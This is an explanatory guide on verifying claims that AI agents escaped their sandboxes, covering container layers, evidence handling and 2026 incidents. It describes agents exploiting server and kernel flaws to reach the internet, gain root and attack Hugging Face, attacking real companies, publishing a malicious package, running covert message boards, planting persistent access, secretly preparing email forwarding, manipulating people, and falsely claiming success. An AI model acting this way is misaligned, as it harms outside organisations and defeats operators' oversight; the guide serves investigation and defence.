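# How to Verify a Report That an AI Model Escaped Its Sandbox

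## What is claimed when a model is said to have escaped

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that turn its outputs into actions on a computer. Companies and researchers usually confine those actions to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code run in it can reach. A sandbox escape happens when an agent's actions get past that limit. The term predates AI agents, and *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin of the US standards institute, listed "escape" among the threats that an operating system should guard against. In 2024, OpenAI gave an early report of a language model as the intruder, describing a hacking exercise in which its model o1 found a misconfigured management interface on the evaluation machine and used it to read protected files. By 2026 the general press was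 covering such reports, which did not all describe the same kind of event.

### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model takes in text and returns text. Willison's *How coding agents work* shows how that text can lead to actions, using a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model's instructions include the format for requesting a city's weather, and the model answers the question with a short string in that format, containing the name of a function and the city. The string has no effect until a separate program, the harness, finds it, runs the function and puts the result (61 degrees, partly cloudy) into the next prompt. The model then uses the result to write its reply. Engineers call this kind of request a tool call. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful tools run whatever commands or code the model writes.

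A model's text has no effect until the harness executes it. *How tool use works*, a page for developers from Anthropic, says, “The model never runs anything on its own.” If a model writes a command to delete a file and the harness discards the command, the file is still there. A model can likewise write that it is now on the open internet without having left the sandbox.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness also has to store the whole exchange and send it again with each new call. The harness's record of one run, with the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, is called the transcript.

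The operator chooses where the commands run. OpenAI's *Architecture* lists a remote sandbox, a container and the developer's own laptop among the options. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, publishes an evaluation harness called Inspect. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect manual, includes a “local” setting that uses the ordinary file system with no sandbox, so an agent run this way has nothing to escape from.

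### Containers, hosts and the way out

Many sandboxes are containers. A container gives a program its own view of the operating system, so that the program should see and affect only itself. But the container still relies on the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on. The kernel is the core of the operating system and decides which program may use which file, device or connection. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the physical hardware. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Recommendations for Securing Cloud Containers* (2021), a virtual machine is a complete operating system with its own kernel, while a container shares one.

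Neither virtual machines nor containers isolate software perfectly. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of both technologies, points out that guests on one machine share its processor, memory and devices, which gives them more access to the host's privileged software than a physically separate computer would have. Containers are the weaker of the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026).

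The agent's commands run in a container, which sits inside a virtual machine on a physical machine in the operator's internal network. The internet is outside that network. A network connection runs from the container through these layers to the internet, and the operator can block it, limit it to a short list of addresses or leave it open. Engineers call the traffic on this connection, together with the controls on it, egress. An agent can therefore get out in two different ways, by breaking through the container to the host or by using the network connection. A container that is securely isolated from its host may still have unrestricted internet access.

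A container's network restrictions are easy to misconfigure. By default, Inspect writes a configuration that cuts the container off from the network. A custom configuration replaces the default entirely, and the container software then allows outbound internet access unless the operator disables it. Network restrictions also apply only to what runs inside the container. A web search tool that runs elsewhere still works, so an agent may fetch web pages without any fault in the sandbox.

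*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes AISI's design, in which the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, while the model runs on a separate system outside both. If an agent escapes such a sandbox, its commands can affect systems outside it, but the model itself does not move.

### Five claims in one headline

Take an invented headline, “AI model breaks out of lab sandbox”. Anyone who repeats it, with the story underneath, is committed to five claims:

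1. **Boundary.** A technical barrier was in force between the agent and the place it reached.
2. **Crossing.** Something done in the run took effect on the far side of the line that the operator had drawn.
3. **Actor.** A model's actions caused it.
4. **Direction.** No person had asked for the act.
5. **Description.** The account gets the extent right: which systems, how far in, with what consequences.

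An escape occurred if the claims about the boundary, the crossing and the actor are all true. The claim about direction determines whether the model drove the escape or a human directed it. Any one of the five claims can be false even if the other four are true.

The boundary claim failed in a set of cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. According to Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its model Claude had reached the production systems of real organisations, three in total. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Claude's commands reached other people's computers, and nobody had asked for an attack on real companies, but no barrier blocked access to the internet. This is nearer to a scope violation, a forbidden act through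 a route that was technically open. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security practitioner's column in TechRadar, attributes the fault to the gap between the boundary in the instructions and the boundary in the technology.

A startling report may describe a model that never got past a barrier. AISI prompted an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings from inside a sandbox whose only network access was through internal proxies. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the operator's full name. It did this without reaching outside the sandbox, partly from domain names in the network configuration.

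Agents also claim escapes that did not happen. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent in a deliberately weakened container must return a secret string from a file on the host. Among the failed runs they examined, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-120B in 66.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never did. In longer runs with newer models, the agents sometimes crashed the sandbox instead. A crash literally breaks the sandbox, but the benchmark counts it as a failure because the agent doesn't return the secret string.

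The actor claim, that the model did it, can be false even when the rest of the report is true. Suppose an intruder with stolen credentials breaks out of a container while an agent is working in it. The barrier was real, something crossed it, nobody had instructed the model to cross it, and the account of the damage is accurate, but the intruder broke out, not the model. A model can also cause a crossing indirectly, when a second program acts on its output. Miner describes findings by the firm Pillar Security in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later executed.

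The claim that a model escaped without being asked is false for every success on SandboxEscapeBench, because the agents knew that escape was the objective. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), which announced the benchmark, reports that models escape through common misconfigurations “when prompted to do so”. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once, which is strong evidence that it can escape such sandboxes but hardly any evidence about what it would do unasked.

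A model can also be instructed to perform some acts in an episode and not others. CNN's *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic instructed a model to break out of its sandbox, and that the model did so and then emailed a researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do. AFP's *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) covers what appears to be the same episode and mentions the email but not the instruction.

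A report can be right about the boundary, the crossing, the actor and whether the model was told to escape, and still describe the escape inaccurately. SandboxEscapeBench, for example, runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that leaves the container is still confined. The headline "Model escapes container" would be true of such a run, but "Breaks out of lab" would not.

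### Four other things that go by the same name

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) distinguishes inner protections, which are constraints on an agent's behaviour that come from its alignment, from outer protections, which are constraints built into its environment. An escape defeats outer protections, whereas a jailbreak defeats inner ones by getting a model to break its content rules. Researchers measure the two separately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can get out of its sandbox, alongside RedCode, which uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether an agent will write or run code already known to be risky.

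A jailbreak and a sandbox escape can each happen without the other. If someone tricks a chatbot with no tools into writing malware, the chatbot hasn't crossed any technical boundary. Companies also often remove the inner protections before a test to see a model's full ability. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers, the filters that block high-risk cyber activity, for the evaluation from which its models broke out and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. With those classifiers off, nobody needed to jailbreak the models.

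Copying the weights is different from leaving the container. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. In a design like AISI's, the machines that store or serve the model are separate from those that run the agent's commands, so leaving the container does not itself copy the model. An employee could also steal the weights on a disk without any agent being involved.

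Self-replication means that a system gets a further copy of itself running, and that the copy can do the same. Copying a file is not enough, since something has to run it and keep it running. Marchand and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR treats the compromise of infrastructure as a prerequisite for autonomous replication, so an escape may be a step towards replication, but evidence of an escape is not evidence of replication. In an easier variant that doesn't involve copying weights, an agent might start a second harness that calls the same company's model. That multiplies the agent, but the company can end it by closing an account.

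Loss of control, in the sense that matters most for policy, means that people can no longer stop or correct the system. TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test* describes a bill in the US Congress that would require a kill switch for the most powerful models, which implies that people have control if the switch works. After most escapes, the operator can still halt the harness, and the model can then issue no more commands. But programs the model has already planted elsewhere may keep running. In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

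Some people use "control" more broadly. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, told AFP that developers do not know how to get models to reliably do what they want. By that standard, any escape that nobody ordered is a small loss of control. This usage is fair, but a loss of control in this sense does not show that anyone tried to stop the system and failed.

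### Why one yes or no misleads

A reported escape may turn out to be one of several other events, and the right response depends on which. An open egress route needs a network engineer. A human intruder needs an incident response team and perhaps the police. An escape on instruction may need no response if it took place in a benchmark. Miner sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of event: an agent that exploited a hole in its containment, an evaluation that people had misconfigured, a file that a trusted outside program ran, and a controlled study with a honeypot, which is an environment set up to tempt an agent and record what it does. A single count of “escapes” that includes all four doesn't measure any one kind of event.

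A "yes" also requires more than it seems to, because all five claims must be true. A reader who gives each claim a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole story a 59% chance. The claims are not really independent, but readers still tend to let their confidence in the most vivid one, usually the crossing, raise their confidence in claims that nobody has checked.

No single record can support all five claims. The transcript is the obvious place to check for direction because it holds the prompts, though a published excerpt may leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not normally see. The transcript is poor evidence about the boundary. In the Anthropic cases, a reader who relied on the prompt would have wrongly concluded that the machines were offline. A claim about the boundary has to be checked against the settings in force at the time,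 such as the firewall rule itself rather than a description of it.

Showing that the sandbox boundary was crossed requires evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the secret string in SandboxEscapeBench or a log kept by the affected company. To attribute the crossing to the model, an investigator has to match that evidence to particular tool calls and rule out everyone else who had access. The description of the escape also has to fit all of these records, including unpublished ones.

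## What counts as a boundary and as crossing it

A sandbox has more than one boundary, and an agent can cross one while remaining inside another. For example, an agent with full administrator rights in its container is still in the container. Anyone checking a report of an escape therefore first has to establish which boundary it concerns. Most of the vocabulary comes from container security, which was developed mainly with human intruders in mind.

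### Five layers around a container

Marchand and colleagues chose the tasks for SandboxEscapeBench by following a scheme from *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025). The scheme sorts the more than 200 weaknesses documented in surveys of container security into five layers.

| Layer | The boundary lies between | What defeats it | "Outside" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration: the software that starts and connects containers across many machines | one workload and the controls of the whole cluster of machines | bypassed control checks, exposed secrets, loose network rules | other workloads, or the cluster itself |
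| Application: the programs that run in the container or serve it | what a program lets its users do and what the program itself can do | flaws in the program, such as unsafe handling of incoming data | whatever the program can reach |
| Engine and runtime: the software that builds and starts the container | the container and the host's files and processes | excessive privileges, exposed management interfaces, runtime flaws | the host |
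| Host and kernel | the container's processes and the kernel they share with the host | kernel flaws, abuse of the features that keep containers apart | the host, with full rights, and every container on it |
| Hardware | programs that share a processor or memory | leaks through the shared parts | data that belongs to another program |

Marchand and colleagues tested three of these layers. They left out hardware, because attacks on it need special equipment and precise timing, and applications, because their flaws depend on the particular program rather than on the container. But the application layer has turned out to matter a great deal for agents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet without any container having to fail. They went through a flaw in JFrog Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, as OpenAI explained in its technical report on the Hugging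 Face incident.

At the runtime layer, an escape often starts when part of the host becomes accessible inside the container. *Investigating Escape Vulnerabilities in Container Runtimes*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, sorted 28 vulnerabilities into seven classes. Escapes were the most common class, and all nine escape exploits it examined further had this cause. An escape can happen even if the operator has made no mistake. The cloud software foundation CNCF (2025) described flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, that could let an attacker write to sensitive parts of the host.

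In a clear example of a kernel escape on 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get out of a container running Artifactory and gain root access (full administrator rights) on the host machine. They then took control of the cluster, which is a crossing at the orchestration layer.

Root access is evidence of an escape only if it is on a machine beyond the boundary that was reportedly crossed. Earlier in July, an agent gained root in a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing service, by exploiting the customer's application. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so a headline saying that Modal itself was breached would have been false.

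Other researchers divide the layers differently. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) groups networks and orchestration together and lists fifteen kinds of risk for that group, nine for the host and seven for the runtime. Because these divisions vary, the name of a layer is less useful to a reader than knowing which two places the boundary separates.

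### When a misconfiguration counts

ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes *Escape to Host* (2021, last revised in October 2025), which covers any break-out from a container or virtual machine to the system underneath. The technique does not require a software flaw. Besides the exploitation of vulnerabilities, MITRE's examples include a container with excessive privileges, a container with the host's file system attached, and a management interface within the container's reach. The malicious program Doki, for instance, ran in a container configured with access to the host's root directory. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry in a separate catalogue for devices, also lists excessive permissions and misconfigurations among the causes of container escape.

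VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, is narrower. It classifies virtual machine escape as a kind of vulnerability exploitation, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1611 Escape to Host Mappings*. The comparison is inexact because the VERIS category covers virtual machines, while most of MITRE's examples involve containers. Still, if an agent got out through a badly configured container, two competent investigators could disagree about whether to call it an escape, and each could cite a standard scheme.

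MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems. Its *Escape to Host* entry has an example that older container schemes didn't need, in which someone changes an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host instead of in the sandbox. The harness controls where each command runs, so an agent that can edit the harness's settings can run its next command on the host without breaking the container.

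### Ways out that these schemes omit

In the ATT&CK entry, "outside" means the host, the hypervisor, or other containers and virtual machines on the same host, but not the internet. Marchand and colleagues also excluded the internet and gave their agents a connection to it from the start. This makes sense for a human intruder, who usually comes in from the internet and gains nothing by reaching it again. But an agent starts inside, where the operator has given it a place to run code, and reaching the internet may be its only goal in escaping.

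Operators can rarely cut off the network completely, because an agent that writes software needs packages and some tasks need web pages. OpenAI supplied packages through Artifactory and, for some workloads, web content through a centrally controlled cache. Each of these services has network access that the container lacks, and an agent that gets a service to fetch something unintended is using that access. OpenAI concluded afterwards that denying direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach and exploit shared services.

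Container schemes also barely cover contact between agents. The orchestration layer includes the network rules that stop one container from connecting to another, but two agents can communicate without a connection if both can write to the same storage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents can also communicate outside the operator's systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private channel.

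An agent might also escape by persuading a person to let it out. Babcock and colleagues listed social engineering among seven problems of AI containment in 2017, but Marchand and colleagues placed it outside the scope of their benchmark, which cannot safely include real operators. According to Hindustan Times, AISI found in August 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were prone to use social engineering to get the results they sought. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are evidence that models try to manipulate people, but not that anyone has let an agent out. If an employee opened a firewall at an agent's request, every technical control would have worked as designed. The configuration history would show an authorised change by an authorised person, and an investigator would need the conversation to learn why it was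 made.

### Internet on 8 July, root on 9 July

OpenAI designed its research environment so that the network controls were separate from the container. In July 2026 the two boundaries failed separately.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory and opened a page on a bug-tracking site. In OpenAI's account, no agent controlled the machine hosting its sandbox that day. On 9 July, an agent working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, gained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night, another agent independently gained the same access and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. Although it had root on its host, the agent stayed offline until it also exploited Artifactory.

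A record of traffic from a sandbox to a public website therefore doesn't prove that the container failed, nor does root access on the host prove internet access. Someone who read only that "the agents escaped" on 8 July could easily assume that the agents controlled the host, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

Agents had already got online through Artifactory on 26 May, before OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, so 8 July is the date of their first success after the rebuild. OpenAI did not name the weakness that gave two agents root on 9 July, so that crossing can't be assigned to any of the five layers. The 8 and 9 July dates come from OpenAI's own reconstruction, though OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

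### A message board and an exposed control service

The Artifactory exploit is easy to classify because a control blocked the agents' traffic and they used a flaw to get around it. In harder cases, it helps to ask what would have stopped the agent if it had tried the direct route, and whether it got past by using access the operator had given it.

The agents' message board, in its original form, was a scope violation at most. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to write their own. They built the board with a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, and they did not exploit any vulnerability. OpenAI had not intended Artifactory to be used this way, but the server's settings did not prevent it.

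Press accounts have been unclear on this point. DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says that hacks in late May and early July helped the agents establish the board. But in OpenAI's chronology, the first message dates from 12 May, two weeks before any agent got online through a flaw in the server.

The July board is harder to classify. After agents compromised the server in June, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents then found another ordinary storage function that still accepted their messages. The new board would look much more like a crossing if OpenAI had made those changes to stop the messages. But OpenAI was closing a security hole, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. No control was in force against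 messages as such, so the July board was also a scope violation. In the June compromise, by contrast, the agents defeated a barrier inside the service by exploiting a vulnerability to turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's.

The o1 case, from OpenAI's 2024 system card for the model, is older and harder to judge. The management interface that o1 found was the control service of Docker, software that creates and manages containers. Anyone who can send commands to this service can do almost anything on the host. According to Marchand and colleagues, o1 found the service by scanning the network and used it to start containers and read the protected files.

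One can argue that o1 did not breach any barrier. The developers of containerd, the runtime that Docker uses, treat access to its control interface as equivalent to root, so whatever an authorised caller does through it is by design. If a control service accepts commands from everyone, then everyone is, in a sense, authorised. On this view, o1 used an open route, and the fault lay entirely with whoever configured the host.

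o1 is better described as having crossed a boundary. The files were protected from direct access, and the model had not been given access to the control service. It looked for a route and used one that the operator had left open by mistake. MITRE would classify this as an escape, and SandboxEscapeBench includes exposed Docker interfaces among its escape tasks. A fair description would add that the model exploited a misconfiguration, which was much easier than finding a new flaw and a minor feat by the standards of 2026.

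### Anthropic's open path

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, the test environments had an open connection to the outside from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using. Claude's task in each exercise was to find a secret string by breaking into another machine on a fictional network.

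In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Hindustan Times reports that it also deleted records.

In another, Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created an email account, registered with the public registry where Python packages are published, and uploaded a malicious package under that package's name. One of the 15 real systems that ran the package was a malware scanner at a security company. Mythos 5 had not known the company existed, but the package sent back the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's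 systems.

In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model could not reach its target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application with well-known techniques, then concluded that the application was real and stopped. Hindustan Times counts a fourth incident, disclosed by September, in which an early Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on a third party's system.

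The victim organisations had their own barriers, some of them weak. Claude got past passwords and exploited faults in web applications, so these were real intrusions, even though the sandbox had no working barrier for Claude to defeat. The statement "Claude did not escape" refers only to the laboratory's boundary, not the victims', so it does not make the story a false alarm.

Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents. DT Next describes them as similar to OpenAI's and names Anthropic in the same sentence. But OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw, while Anthropic's used an open connection, so this description doesn't show which of the two happened at Meta or Google. It is also unclear which happened in the separate OpenAI cases that TechRadar mentions, in which models exceeded their intended limits in other firms' test environments.

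### Whether an open route is an escape

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models "broke out of what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment". Anthropic said its models had used "an open path", whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a novel vulnerability. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but conceded that the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

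Good arguments support Fortune's wording. The environment was supposed to be isolated, and the agent's actions took effect outside it. Whether the laboratory's firewall was broken or missing makes no difference to a company whose database Claude had read. MITRE has long counted misconfigured containers under escape, so requiring a defeated barrier would be stricter than ordinary security practice. That requirement would also favor the most careless laboratories, because one that never set up a working barrier could never have an escape on its record.

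A broad definition, however, would group together events that are evidence for different things. An agent that exploits an unknown flaw to get online has shown an ability that would threaten well-built sandboxes, but one that sends a request over a working connection has shown almost nothing about its ability to get out, whatever it does afterwards. The definition would also include trivial cases that few people would call a break-out, such as an agent downloading a software manual after its operator forgot to disable the internet. And MITRE's misconfiguration cases mostly involve a container that is still separate from its host, so the intruder has to create or find an opening, whereas in Anthropic's runs there was no separation from the internet to begin with.

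The narrower definition is better for verification because an investigator can check settings and logs to see whether a barrier was in force. Whether an environment was "supposed" to be isolated depends on what the operator intended, and the operator is often the only witness. Operators also have reasons to prefer one label. Anthropic was describing its own product next to a competitor's, and "open path" makes a model look better than "escape" does. Anthropic's classification holds up because it depends on how the test machines were configured, which METR or another outside reviewer could examine, and not on Anthropic's view of Claude's character.

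The objection about careless laboratories still has merit. Whoever counts escapes should therefore also publish a separate count of containment failures through open routes, because the escape count alone would leave out some of the year's most damaging events.

### How far it got

Even a correctly labelled escape may have amounted to very little. The extent of an event can be put on a ladder with five rungs:

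1. **Planned.** The agent worked out or prepared a way across and did not use it.
2. **Attempted.** The agent tried, and the boundary held.
3. **Crossed.** Something that the agent did took effect on the far side.
4. **Affected an outside system.** The agent changed a system beyond the operator's control, ran code on it or took data from it without permission.
5. **Persisted.** The agent's access, or code that it had planted, outlasted the run.

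*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident from October 2026 that belongs on the lowest rung. In a training run with an internal model, an OpenAI agent had the task of writing a document about health and fitness. The agent's harness replaced the long history of the run with a summary, a routine step that keeps the text within the model's limit. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it failed to find one, it prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case. The scripts never ran and no email went out, so the claim "AI secretly forwards emails" would be false. If the scripts had run and no control blocked mail to that address, the result would have been a scope violation, not an escape.

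The agent that had root on its host on 9 July could not get online, so for the moment it was on the second rung with respect to the internet. Failed attempts can leave traces. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it and failed, but it wrote a file to the server in the process.

The poisoned image cache shows why the rung depends on the boundary. A container starts from an image, a packaged copy of the software it will run, and the Artifactory server kept copies of trusted images for OpenAI's evaluations. Beginning on 9 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in the server to store their own image under a trusted name. The aim was for the machine they had to attack in their exercise to load the image and run their code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any other workload had loaded or run the false image. The agents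 had therefore crossed into the server's cache but had only attempted to cross into the target machine. It is fair to say that agents poisoned OpenAI's software supply, but the evidence OpenAI reported does not show that they took over other machines through it.

A crossing may also work in only one direction. An agent that can only read websites can do far less harm than one that can also write to them. The page that agents opened on 8 July put them on the third rung, because they had reached the internet but changed nothing there. According to DT Next, researchers at the startup Parse found that the agents could at first read websites but not submit data to them, and that the agents tried many methods to get round this. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links as part of that effort.

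By 13 July the agents were well onto the fourth rung, having run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic's three incidents reached the same rung without a sandbox escape, while an agent that gains root on its host and goes no further has escaped without harming anyone outside. The ladder measures only how far an event went, so whether it got there by escape or by scope violation is a separate question.

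Persistence, the fifth rung, is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't require a running program. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents planted a script that kept fetching new instructions. On OpenAI's side, they left key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model found it and used it to make themselves administrators again. The key material let them produce a new administrator credential whenever they wanted one, without keeping any software running on the server. Agents had also created lasting administrator accounts on OpenAI's server in June, before they reached Hugging Face's production systems, so an event can reach the fifth rung without passing through the fourth.

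## The traces that show a boundary was crossed

An agent's container may exist for only a few minutes. When the harness deletes it, the running programs, open connections and new files inside it normally disappear too. Anyone who checks an escape report a week later has to rely on records from other machines, if somebody saved them in time.

### Saving evidence before it disappears

Almost everything done on a computer changes something on it, but the changes last for different lengths of time. The contents of memory vanish when the power goes off, while a log on disk may survive for months. Investigators therefore copy the shortest-lived evidence first. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86; Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a standard American manual, gives this order for a machine that is still running: network connections, login sessions,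 memory, running processes, open files, network settings and the system clock. The files on disk can be copied afterwards.

Investigators need to copy a container's files before the container is deleted, because it usually writes its changes to a temporary layer on top of its image that is deleted with it. Orchestration software also replaces failed containers automatically, so a crash that should alert investigators may also destroy the evidence they need. Since 2022, Kubernetes, a widely used orchestration program, has offered a checkpoint feature that saves a container's memory and processes to a file and lets the container keep running. But a person or an automatic rule has to flag the container as suspicious while it still exists. The host makes the copy, so an agent with root access to the host could interfere with it.

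A better safeguard is for each machine to copy its log entries to another machine as it writes them. An agent that later gains root can falsify new entries, but it can't change the existing copies unless it also gets into the machine that stores them. An agent could get that access. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from its cloud secrets store, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

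Stopping an intruder can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI found its Artifactory server compromised on 5 July, it took the server offline and preserved the storage. After the 19 July alert, it reimaged the compromised machines, wiping them and reinstalling their software. Reimaging removes an intruder's hidden programs and any traces that existed only on those machines, so investigators need to copy the data first.

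Once investigators have a copy of a file, they compute its hash, a short value calculated from the whole file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the investigators give the hash to someone else on the first day, a reviewer can check months later that the file is still the same. The hash can't show that the file was accurate to begin with, since a forged log has a hash too. Hashes also help show what an intruder left unchanged. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, reports that the container images and packages on Hugging Face matched their expected hashes. This is good evidence that the agents did not alter them, provided the agents could not change the list of expected hashes.

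The chain of custody is the written record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. NIST's guide recommends keeping one and analyzing only copies of the evidence. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), the international guideline on handling digital evidence, adds that an outsider should be able to audit the process, and that the same method should give the same result when repeated with the same tools or different ones. These rules were meant for evidence that might be used in court, and few escape reports include such formal records. A reader can still ask who exported a log, from which system, and what they filtered out.

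Investigators can combine two logs only if the clocks match. Machines normally synchronise with a common time source, and investigators convert all times to one time zone, usually UTC. To check that the clocks match, they find an event that appears in both logs, such as a single web request, and measure the difference between its two timestamps. Some uncertainty usually remains. For example, METR had to reconstruct the times of the messages on the agents' board and warned that they might be slightly off.

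### What each layer records

A crossing leaves different records depending on where it happens, and almost every one of them could have an innocent cause.

| Where | What a crossing can leave | Who usually holds the record | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | host files or data that should not be visible inside; commands aimed at the host | the operator, if the harness saved them before deletion | someone built those files into the image, or asked the agent to describe its surroundings |
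| Host | a process from the container running outside its limits; new files or accounts; a kernel crash | the operator, or a cloud provider that manages the machine | an administrator fixing a fault, or a monitoring program that needs full rights |
| Orchestrator | new containers, new privileges or secrets read under a container's identity | the operator of the cluster, or its cloud provider | an automatic upgrade or deployment |
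| Network | a connection, name lookup or proxy request to a forbidden address | the operator and the network provider | a permitted package download, or a rule that never blocked the address |
| Cloud account | a sandbox's credentials used from a new place or for an unfamiliar service | the account's owner and the cloud provider | an engineer's script that borrows the same credentials |
| Outside target | a login, upload, request or changed file | the outside organisation | another person with the same leaked password, or a security scanner |

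The operator controls, or can at least request, most of these records. The outside target's logs are normally the only ones held by someone with no reason to protect the laboratory, though the target has interests of its own, such as making the intruder sound formidable.

Some of the records may be missing. Kubernetes keeps an audit log only if the operator sets one up, and by default it deletes its routine event records after an hour. Other records are hard to read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic.

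An intrusion that gets far usually leaves traces from several rows of the table. Elastic, a security company, describes the agents at Hugging Face moving from one container towards control of its host and the cluster, collecting cloud credentials and spreading from there. A series of traces is much harder to explain away than a single one. Routine maintenance could explain an unexpected root process on a host, but not an outside login a minute later with a password stored only on that host.

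### Information that exists only outside

If an agent returns with information it could have found only beyond the boundary, investigators can confirm the crossing without interpreting logs. Security contests have long used this method. The organisers hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a protected place, and contestants prove they got in by producing it. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an agent could not realistically guess it. However, if a copy exists in a setup script or an old transcript, the agent may have found it there without crossing the boundary.

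A canary works in a similar way but raises an alarm without the agent having to tell anyone what it found. The operator might leave a password on the host that opens nothing and have a separate service report any attempt to use it. An alarm shows that somebody used the password, but that could be an employee or a program that checks for leaked credentials, and the password may have come from a backup rather than the host. If each planted password is unique to one location, the alarm at least identifies where the password came from. An agent that reaches the host but doesn't try the password won't trigger an alarm.

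SandboxEscapeBench uses a secret string as a flag of this kind. Marchand and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, put the string outside all of the container's namespaces, the kernel divisions that determine what is visible inside a container. An answer counted only if it matched the string exactly. The researchers also ran versions in which they gave the model the solution, to confirm that every task was solvable and that the scoring worked.

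In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each task. The strongest models usually succeeded on the easier tasks, which would take a specialist less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels and in none at the top two. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of all its attempts. The paper gives the rate for Opus 4.5 as 49% in one place and 56% in another. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

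The failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, far fewer than the older GPT-5, and the researchers suggested that changes in training had weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, and it wrote something that looked like a refusal in nearly half of its runs, so it may have been less willing rather than less able. Models also succeeded steadily more often when they could process more text, so Marchand and colleagues caution that failure on a given budget doesn't show that a model can't exploit a weakness.

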